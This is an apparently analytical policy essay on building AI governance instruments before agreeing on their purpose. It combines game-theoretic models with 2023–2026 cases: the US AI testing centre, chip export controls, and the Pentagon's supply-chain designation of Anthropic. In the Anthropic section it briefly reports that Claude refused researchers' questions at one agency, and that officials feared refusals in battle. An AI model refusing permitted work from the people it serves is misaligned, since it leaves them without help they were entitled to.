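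Besley and Persson's evidence supports the part about common needs better than the part about losing power. Countries that spent more of the years between 1816 and 1975 fighting external wars tend to have more private credit and to collect more of their income in income tax. Besley and Persson do not claim that war caused this, and some of the correlations weaken when they compare only countries in the same region. As an example of political stability, they cite Britain from 1715 to 1759, when the Whigs dominated Parliament and taxes rose from 16% to 20% of GDP. That fits the theory, but Britain also fought major wars in those years. They knew of no systematic evidence for their prediction that stability matters most where governments give their opponents little weight.

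The model leaves out two difficulties that an AI coalition would face. First, everyone in the model agrees about how likely a war is, whereas an advocate of light-touch regulation may think an AI emergency is very unlikely. To him, a power to restrain companies is like a tax office in a long peace, because his rivals would mostly use it against people like him. Second, the governing group in the model can build a tax office without its rivals' consent. The AI groups would probably need each other's votes, so the group that expects to lose control could refuse.

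### Why shared control discourages experiments

Winter and Bullock want governments to learn more before they choose. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2010) shows why learning can be worth less to people who have to choose together. In its main model, an odd number of people decide continually, by majority vote, whether to try a reform or keep the existing arrangement, which pays everyone the same. The reform pays well for people it suits and nothing for the others, and whether it suits one person is independent of whether it suits anyone else. People can find out only by trying it. Anyone who receives a benefit knows that the reform suits her, and those still waiting grow steadily more pessimistic.

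Voters have two things to fear from a reform. One is the *loser trap*, in which the winners become a majority and keep the reform for good, so the losers are stuck with it. The other is *winner frustration*, in which a voter benefits from the reform but the others vote to end it.

The loser trap appears in a simpler case where everyone learns at once. Ann, Ben and Carol run a farm together that pays each of them 2 a year. A new way of running it would pay 3 to anyone it suits and nothing to anyone else. They know it suits Ann, and there is a 40% chance that it suits Ben and the same chance that it suits Carol. They can try it briefly at no cost, find out whom it suits, and then choose by majority vote.

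- With a 40% chance, it suits Ben, who joins Ann in keeping it and gets 3.
- With a 24% chance, it suits Carol but not Ben, so the two women keep it and he gets nothing.
- With a 36% chance, it suits neither of them, so they vote it out and Ben gets 2.

Ben and Carol can each expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.92 from the trial, which is less than the 2 they each have now. They vote against it, although it would raise the expected total for the three of them from 6 to 6.48. If Ben alone could decide afterwards, he would expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 and would try it.

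Strulovici finds that groups in his main model stop experimenting sooner than any uncertain member would if she made all the decisions, and sooner than a planner maximizing total welfare would. As the group grows very large, its members vote as if there were nothing to learn. Faster learning does not always solve the problem, because people can still end up in the loser trap.

Option value can even be negative in a version where the reform can bring bad news as well as good. A group may then reject a reform that it expects to benefit it more than the existing arrangement, because it foresees how later majorities will use what they learn. Learning before acting was always worth something in the earlier example of a single government, but it may not be when several groups share control.

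Requiring everyone's consent to continue the reform guarantees that its option value is never negative, because nobody can be kept in it against their will. But it also lets one loser end a reform that benefits everyone else. Strulovici shows that voters could in theory do better with a rule that requires more votes for the reform as time passes.

These results assume that voters behave as strategically as the theory predicts. *Collective experimentation* reports a laboratory test of a simple model with the same bias. Groups did better under majority rule than under the theoretically recommended rule, which does not allow votes partway through the experiment. Real groups may therefore handle shared control better than the voters in Strulovici's model, although a laboratory game has much lower stakes than AI policy.

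His model fits people who do not yet know whether an instrument will help them. A small AI company may be unsure whether government testing will win it customers or burden it with paperwork, and it may fear that larger companies will vote to keep the tests either way. The model fits advocates of a halt or of a national lead less well, because they already know what they want and are mainly unsure who will be in charge.

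A halt advocate could also apply the model to AI development itself, treating it as the risky course that society is trying out. In the version where the only news is harm, groups can continue such a course for too long, because people who have not yet been harmed ignore those who have.

### Lasting capacity and changeable purposes

The argument about control conflicts with the argument that institutions acquire lasting purposes of their own. If a new president can redirect a testing centre in a week, path dependence has not fixed its purpose. Who the president is matters much less if the centre's staff would carry on as before regardless. Critics of deferral may use both arguments, but the more one applies to a particular decision, the less the other does.

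Staff who resist orders can therefore protect a group from a hostile controller. In the last section's example, staff who leaned towards alarm made the instrument worth 7.25 before building costs. Suppose they follow their own judgement with probability *r* and obey the controller otherwise. With even odds that the controller is hostile and *L* at 25, an obedient instrument is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 25 = −5 before costs. Building costs 2, so it pays if 7.25*r* − 5(1 − *r*) > 2, which requires *r* above about 0.57. A group that fears the controller should therefore prefer stubborn staff, even if they raise too many false alarms. With *L* at 0, an obedient instrument is worth 7.5, and stubborn staff are no help.

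Both arguments can hold when an instrument's capacity lasts but its purpose changes. Besley and Persson assume this in their model, where the tax office is permanent and each new government decides what to do with the revenue. Lewis found that government activities often outlive the agencies that ran them, which suggests that the assumption is fairly realistic. A group in this position can neither abolish the instrument nor count on it to keep serving the group's interests.

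They can also hold when some people can change an instrument's purpose much more easily than others can. A president may be able to redirect an agency by order, while his opponents in Congress would have to override his veto to reverse the change, which is very hard.

Timing can also reconcile them. An instrument may be easy to steer in its first year, when it has few staff and no routines, and hard to steer ten years later. A group deciding whether to defer should then care most about who will control the instrument first. In Strulovici's main model, the reform can end only before its winners have a majority, because after that they keep it permanently.

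A lasting instrument also gives each group more chances to control it. Suppose the two rival groups build it only once, control is decided again each term, and gains and losses add up over *n* terms. Both can then gain if *L* < *G* − 2*c*/*n*. The limit on *L* rises from 11 for one term to 13 for two, and approaches 15 as the number of terms grows. This makes deferral somewhat safer for groups that can wait for a better term, but not for those halt advocates and national-lead advocates who think one bad term would be final.

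## What has become of AI governance instruments already built

The US government's AI testing centre has had three names in three years and has worked under two presidents who wanted different things from it. Since 2022, officials have tightened, loosened and again tightened US chip export controls. In 2026 the Department of War used two procurement laws, written with hostile suppliers in mind, against an American AI company. Each of these instruments had a stated purpose from the start, so none is a pure case of building first and agreeing on a purpose later. But if later officials could set aside a declared purpose, they would probably find it even easier to redirect an instrument whose purpose a coalition had left open.

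### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to advance the science and practice of AI safety. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. NIST also set up a consortium of companies and universities to support "safe and trustworthy AI", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The institute could not compel anyone and depended on voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 to let it test their models before release. Congress had passed no law creating the institute, so a new commerce secretary was free to reorganise it.

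In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that its main role stayed more or less the same. Staff would still test models for risks, write security guidance and develop voluntary standards with industry. In May 2026, the institute's consortium dropped "safety" from its name and gained a focus on innovation and adoption. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six working groups, including one on risks and impacts and another on chemical and biological security.

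The White House intervened much more directly in 2026. In April a former Anthropic researcher became the centre's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

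In May the centre announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. White House officials made the centre take the announcement down while they finished an executive order. In June, a week after Trump signed it, the Journal reported that Cairncross and others had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Staff kept testing models, but only the government saw the results.

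Executive Order 14409 gave the most important decisions to other people. It created a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, both sets the standard for the test and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for access up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. Mingyan Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that nobody outside can catch a mistake when one official does both jobs. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

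In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), just after Trump ordered agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says the order changes very little else for now. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross.

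In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously, officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The April director's replacement had resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST was also running the centre. It had still not resumed publishing, although members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

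Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, so Clayton may influence the centre without running it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that such appointments frame model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

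Some people think a closer link to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs, since its budget is $10 million a year. Test results also matter more if they reach somebody with the power to act on them. But the budget had not grown by November, and critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to suit the technology industry.

The Commerce Department may have made such interference easier. In August it removed explicit prohibitions on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter to Lutnick from Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a Democrat. Scientists at the testing centre can no longer cite those prohibitions when refusing an improper order. Wyden is mainly concerned with official statistics and gives no example involving the centre.

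Officials had at least one good reason for some secrecy, because a public report on which model is best at finding software flaws would help attackers choose a model. That reason is weaker for assessments of other capabilities, or of how well a model's safeguards work.

The technical work continued throughout. In February 2025, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, the centre announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem that Scale published in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover knowledge that people could use for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered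 even when they identified that a question might be dangerous, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

The government had chosen to start with chemistry, so at least one safety concern outlasted both name changes. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, offered to build similar tests in any field officials cared about, and said the policy decisions were the government's to make. One would expect this of a contractor that wanted an instrument to grow and had little stake in its purpose.

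AI companies have also come to defend the centre. OpenAI has asked for it to have more money and responsibility, and has talked to officials about preserving its power. The company may value the staff's expertise, but it also has a commercial motive, because security officials might be quicker to delay a release than the civilian testers OpenAI has worked with for years. The centre therefore has a constituency, as theories of institutional change predict, though OpenAI's support did not save the public reports.

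### The British institute

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour won the next election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They presented better security as a way to support economic growth. The new focus narrowed the institute's mandate, but much of its earlier work had already been on dangerous capabilities, and it continued to do testing and research.

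The Associated Press reports that the British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, which would be roughly $80 million a year. Winter and Bullock put the ratio closer to ten. They add that Conservative and Labour governments both made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of the institute's performance targets. The larger budget has not obviously led to more tests. In late 2025 the institute published a report based on testing more than 30 advanced models, while the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by the following May. These counts may not be comparable, since one model can need several evaluations.

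Outsiders can see much more of the British institute's work than of its American counterpart's. The British institute kept publishing research after its change of name, and it gives away Inspect, the software it developed for running tests. British advocates of halting AI development and of light-touch regulation can therefore argue about the same published results, while CAISI has released no new assessments since June.

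This difference arose because successive British ministers have wanted roughly the same things from the institute, so it has kept most of its character through a change of government. The institute is part of a government department and no Act of Parliament defines its purpose, so a minister could still restrict it as quickly as the White House restricted CAISI.

### Chip export controls

The American chip controls are a year older than either institute, and companies must comply with them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and its default was to refuse them. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes and systems of repression. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States needed "as large of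 a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Officials did not say the controls were meant to slow AI development everywhere for safety.

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed versions for China with slower connections. BIS dropped the second limit in October 2023, and Nvidia then made a much weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules.

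BIS measures a chip's *total processing performance* (TPP) by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, and the H20's TPP is about 2,400.

Trump's officials tightened these controls, then started charging for exceptions. They halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from such sales. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than six times the H20's and more than three times the limit.

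Lawyers questioned the 15% arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement also looks like conversion, since officials had built the licensing system to deny China chips and were now using it to raise money. But the administration also argued that selling China somewhat older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If that was the real reason, officials still wanted a national lead and had changed their minds only about how to get it.

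Whoever controls a rule can disable it without repealing it, as happened with the US AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published the rule in January 2025, just before leaving office. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of some model weights. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it, but they did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

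There was also confusion about a rule still in force. At the end of May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have exploited a gap in enforcement for 18 months, while Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

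The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese companies, or those of certain other countries, with more than 12 million TPP, the power of about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

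BIS issued the rule but described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. As with the testing centre, the agency kept its formal role while officials closer to the president decided what it would do.

The administration was relaxing the controls at about the same time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had spent recent months pressing staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A licensing system makes it easy to do both, since much depends on how officials treat each application. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that officials will review applications case by case under the new rule, so its effect will also depend on who reviews them.

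Export controls, which started with chip sales to China, have also come to cover American models, including the two that Anthropic had to suspend.

Much survived these changes. BIS still runs the licensing system, sales of the best chips to China still need its permission, and the 2026 rule measures rented computing power in the same units officials have used for years. This is what path dependence predicts, since companies and officials had already learned to work with the measure. Because this system already existed, the administration could also extend the controls to rented computing without first hiring a licensing staff or teaching exporters how to comply.

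But an instrument can outlast the choices it was built to preserve. A later president could ban H200 sales again, but could not get back the chips already in China. The option-value argument favours delaying irreversible steps, and here the irreversible step is the sale. Each approval permanently reduces what a later administration can achieve through the licensing office, even if the office itself is unchanged.

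### The Department of War and Anthropic

Congress did not create the powers in this dispute to govern AI. One law, section 3252, lets the military exclude suppliers that pose a "supply chain risk". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives federal agencies a similar power. Congress passed FASCSA amid worries about Russian and Chinese technology companies, and officials normally reserved the "supply chain risk" label for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

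The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he formally did so four days later, on 3 March 2026. He had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the emergency law that Winter and Bullock do not want to expand. The designations let the government stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in government work.

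The department maintains that this is a practical problem about weapons. In a November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's terms forbid uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. Many of the department's suppliers develop weapons, he said, and he argued that a product they cannot use for their work puts the supply chain at risk. The restrictions Michael describes are wider than the two objections usually reported.

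In court, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would breach its terms. Officials feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a battle, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic answers that the department is punishing it for a disagreement about contract terms. The company argues, in a petition described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also says the government's reading of FASCSA would give him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who had shown no hostility.

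Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties support Anthropic. They point to the four days between the announcement and the formal decision as a sign that Hegseth decided first and found reasons later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also reports that they fear AI companies will avoid building in safeguards if the department can punish them for safeguards it dislikes.

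Two courts reached different results under the two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the section 3252 designation was invalid under the statute and was an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the FASCSA designation two to one. Its judges did not dispute Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive, but the majority held that FASCSA does not require one.

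The statutes' wording may help explain this. Section 3252 defines the risk by what "an adversary" might do to a system, whereas FASCSA refers to "any person". Legislators who had mainly foreign threats in mind gave FASCSA the wider definition, which later let a secretary use it against an American company in a contract dispute.

The appeals court also gave the government the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous points because national security was involved. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had fixed the refusals that the court cited.

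On the public evidence, Hegseth probably wanted to punish Anthropic, but the department's concern may also have been real. The military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks collapsed, which suggests that commanders found them useful and reliable enough for immediate use. But a commander could rely on a model today and still reasonably worry that its maker might object to the next operation. A controller with mixed motives is hard for a court to restrain, because judges can uphold the decision if the respectable motive is reasonable on its own.

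On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later the petition was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA designation stands for now, and the government needed to win under only one of the laws to keep it in force.

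The dispute is a reason to be wary of new AI instruments that grant broadly worded powers, especially powers officials do not already have. It also weakens the case for refusing to build a new instrument. Hegseth needed no AI law to put pressure on an AI company, so blocking every new power over AI since 2023 would not have prevented this.

### How well the three arguments fit

These cases most strongly support the argument about control. With a few instructions, the White House ended the testing centre's public reports, removed its director and took down an announcement. The commerce secretary changed the centre's declared purpose without asking Congress. With export controls, one administration refused to enforce its predecessor's rule, offered exceptions for a share of the revenue, and later extended the system again. Staff at the centre had three years of established routines, and staff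 at the Bureau of Industry and Security had far more, but neither group prevented these changes.

Institutional habits better explain what stayed the same. Testers kept testing, an agreement with a contractor lasted through two name changes, and chip officials kept their units of measurement. But there is little sign yet that staff have used any of these instruments for their own ends. That may only be because the instruments made for AI are new. The oldest, the chip controls, date from October 2022, while the agencies on which Selznick and others based their theories had often had much longer to change.

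The option-value argument also has some support. When models with dangerous cyber capabilities appeared in 2026, the government already had experienced testers and working agreements with developers. It then gave some of the key decisions to another group, and the public lost access to new findings. Building capacity early can therefore keep options open for the government, but not for everyone who supported building it.

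The harm also varied with the kind of instrument. People who relied on CAISI's reports can still use the old ones and look to Britain for new tests. Anthropic lost military business, and its contractors may have had to remove its products, though the company still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Information seems safer than compulsion in a hostile controller's hands, but the British institute's results are a useful substitute only because another government paid for them.

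These cases are too few to support much generalisation. Nobody chose them at random, and reporters are more likely to notice a sacked director than a laboratory whose mandate stays the same. Some of what the public knows about CAISSI comes from anonymous officials, who may have had their own quarrels with the White House. All the cases except the British one are American, and most of the large changes happened under one president. He claims more control over agencies than most of his predecessors did, so it is hard to tell which changes any new controller would have made.

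The cases also cannot show what would have happened if the founders had acted differently. If supporters of the AI Safety Institute had insisted in 2023 that Congress define its purpose in law, they might have got a more durable institute or none at all. They did state a purpose, and it protected the institute very little. But a commerce secretary could rewrite that purpose, so this is weak evidence about how much protection a purpose that only Congress could change would have given.

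The centre's history matters for Winter and Bullock's strategy, which relies on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous regulators. Such oversight can work. Presidential advisers warned in 2026 that excessive testing might slow deployment, and the White House was clearly able to restrain the centre. But the same control let the White House keep the centre's assessments from legislators and voters, who need to learn from them for the strategy to work.

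White House oversight therefore mainly protects against an overactive agency. It does little to stop a president from hiding inconvenient results, and may make that easier. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to write the centre into law with more money and a wider mandate, which would make it harder for a president to abolish. Unless that law also required the centre to publish, its staff could still end up testing models for the White House alone. Questions from Congress would not be enough to get the reports back. Members began asking about them in August, and the centre was still not publishing in November.

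## Which camp's ends built capacity tends to serve

Before a group helps build an instrument whose use is still undecided, it wants to know who usually gains from such instruments. People in the AI debate disagree. Some expect governments to use them against foreign rivals. Others expect regulators to use them against the industry, or the largest companies to use them against smaller ones. Still others think they strengthen whoever runs the executive branch, whatever that person wants from AI.

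### A national lead

Governments have defence and intelligence agencies whose permanent job is to gain advantages over other states, and no agency of similar size has the job of slowing AI down. If Congress creates a new way to test models, the officials best placed to use the results are already competing with China. In September 2026, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

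The calls had come from the heads of the leading AI companies. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thought this could gain time without giving up the companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that he also asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

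Chinese officials saw the proposal as an attempt to hold their country back. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It also accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China wants the chips, so its government would probably object to the controls anyway. But even an official in Beijing who feared AI as much as Amodei does would find it hard to tell this kind of pacing from containment.

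An opinion article, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, makes a similar criticism using a model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two countries race to build advanced AI. The model varies the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of the technology would be, and how sure they are that there is a prize at all. Depending on these, the countries may both pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear being cheated. The leader may also pause while the laggard sprints, which Amodei wants chip controls to prevent. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if it loses access to chips. Chip controls could still limit how fast it sprints. But if the countries' leaders believe that the winner takes everything, the model leaves them very little room for an agreement.

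A national lead in AI could also help people who want to slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending America's lead over China to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. Their list also includes technology for verifying agreements between countries that do not trust each other. Advocates of a national lead and advocates of pacing could both support the whole programme, and would disagree only when somebody proposed using the lead to slow down.

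The record partly supports the idea that capacity serves a national lead. Security officials run the main American test of models' cyber capabilities, and the chip controls began as a policy against China. But the government later sold exceptions to those controls. And despite Chinese criticism of Amodei's essay, the White House agreed with China later in September to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

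### Restriction

Light-touch advocates expect officials who receive a power to use it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, makes this argument about a bill that would let the government order AI systems to shut down. He thinks this power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety, which would leave "a sort of false baseline". Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), which draws on an interview with him, attributes America's lack of a commercial drone industry to years of approvals and paperwork.

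Nuclear power is probably the best-known case for this view. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated reactors, and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new commission did not approve construction of another reactor between 1978 and 2012. Its officials had good reason to be cautious, because they would get the blame for an accident but no credit for cheap electricity.

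Regulation was only one cause. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, interest rates were rising, and utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The old commission had held similar licensing powers, but its critics thought it was too friendly to the industry. French officials could refuse a licence too, but their government wanted reactors, and France brought more than fifty into service between the late 1970s and the end of the 1990s. The American case therefore suggests only that a regulator responsible solely for safety may become restrictive, not that officials with powers generally do. In 2024 Congress told the current commission to rewrite its mission so that its rules would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

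American officials have used existing powers to restrict AI models, but they have also kept their new testing scheme voluntary and resisted calls for a slowdown. A power created in 2026 would therefore have gone first to officials who mostly did not want to use it, although their successors might.

### Pacing for people who want AI to go faster

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, questions whether slowing AI has to serve people who want to restrict it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three kinds of pacing:

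- *Input limits* reduce the resources, such as computing power, that go into improving AI.
- *Safety gates* make developers meet a safety standard before they go further.
- *Speed limits* allow only so much progress in a given time.

He thinks lasting pacing would combine all three in sequence. Input limits are popular because they are fairly easy to measure and agree on, but he thinks companies could game them just as easily.

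Leicht argues that pacing could be decent "accelerationist" policy. The worst outcome for someone who wants fast progress is a crackdown in which the government nearly nationalises the industry or lets security officials decide who may build AI. Like Bullock, he expects politicians to regulate crudely if the technology takes them by surprise, perhaps by closing a laboratory or two. Slower progress would give institutions time to adapt and make such a panicked response less likely.

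Whether a light-touch advocate should accept pacing depends on how much it reduces the danger of a crackdown. Suppose he would lose 5 units from pacing and 50 from a crackdown. He should then accept pacing if it lowers the chance of a crackdown by more than ten percentage points. But pacing also gives officials the data, staff and legal precedents they would need for a crackdown, so it could make one more likely.

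Amodei's November proposals would both slow AI development and make it conditional on safety. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it already waits 14 days before using that model to develop future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to caps on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposes no values for the thresholds and would let an agency such as CAISSI set them.

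The choice of agency would matter a great deal. A halt advocate running it could set the thresholds very low and keep extending the wait, which would come close to banning automated research. A light-touch advocate could set the thresholds so high that no company ever reached them. The White House would now have considerable influence over both decisions because it has taken so much control of CAISSI.

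### The largest developers

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few large companies each have a lot at stake and can organise easily, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight the rules. Companies may also welcome rules that keep new competitors out.

Critics of Amodei think he is doing this. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules made for companies with many lawyers would let the incumbents write them and then, in the words of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), "close the club". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further and claims that the proposed auditors would come from a movement tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. The article is a polemic and does not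 show that any evaluator has changed a finding to suit the company. But Anthropic does want to influence the rules. In June Amodei announced that the company was publishing its own legislative proposal on model testing and intended to give the proposal substantial financial backing.

The argument about compliance costs is weaker than the argument about who writes the rules. Amodei wants his rules to cover only frontier companies, so a start-up would not pay for the audits until it had become a serious competitor. He also thinks states should remain free to pass stronger laws, and that companies that obey federal rules should still be liable for harm. A company that wanted only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, while Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

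Large companies could still gain from an agreement to limit the rate of progress. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei's plan would include an exemption from competition law to allow such an agreement. If every company slowed down equally, those in front would stay in front and could spend less on racing each other. Pacing advocates might accept that in exchange for a slowdown, but smaller companies would have no such reason to accept it.

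Companies can also comply without changing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but thinks any large developer could game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another for its own use. He wants much stricter regulation than Thierer does, yet both expect companies to do what the rules require and perhaps nothing more. In that case, the largest developers would gain official approval while giving up little.

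### Executive power

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This concern applies whatever those officials want. One president might use a testing centre to promote exports and the next might use it to justify a halt, but both would have more power over companies than presidents had before.

This answer fits what happened to CAISSI and Anthropic better than the others do. It also explains why each of the others can look right for a while, since a president may want a national lead, fewer rules or help for favoured companies.

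But it is also the hardest to test, because almost anything a government does with an instrument can count as executive power. It is informative only if it predicts that presidents will keep the powers they receive and that courts and legislatures will seldom stop them. The evidence so far is mixed, since Anthropic won in one court and lost in another, and British ministers left their testing institute free to publish.

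Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating any regulatory body that officials or a few companies are likely to misuse, or putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. These conditions are sensible, but applying them means judging each instrument separately, because some are much easier to misuse than others.

### What each group could do with five instruments

The table gives one use of each instrument for each group. It assumes that current American law still applies, that only officials see test results and incident reports, and that chip tracking covers only exported chips. Italics mark uses that would need another law, agreement or power.

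| Instrument | Halt advocates | Pacing advocates | National-lead advocates | Light-touch advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | *Stop the training of models that fail* | *Require a pass before further training* | Learn which models could serve as weapons | *Cite good results against new rules* |
| Incident reporting | *Show the public why AI should stop* | *Slow down when incidents increase* | Learn how foreign attackers use AI | *Let victims sue instead of regulating* |
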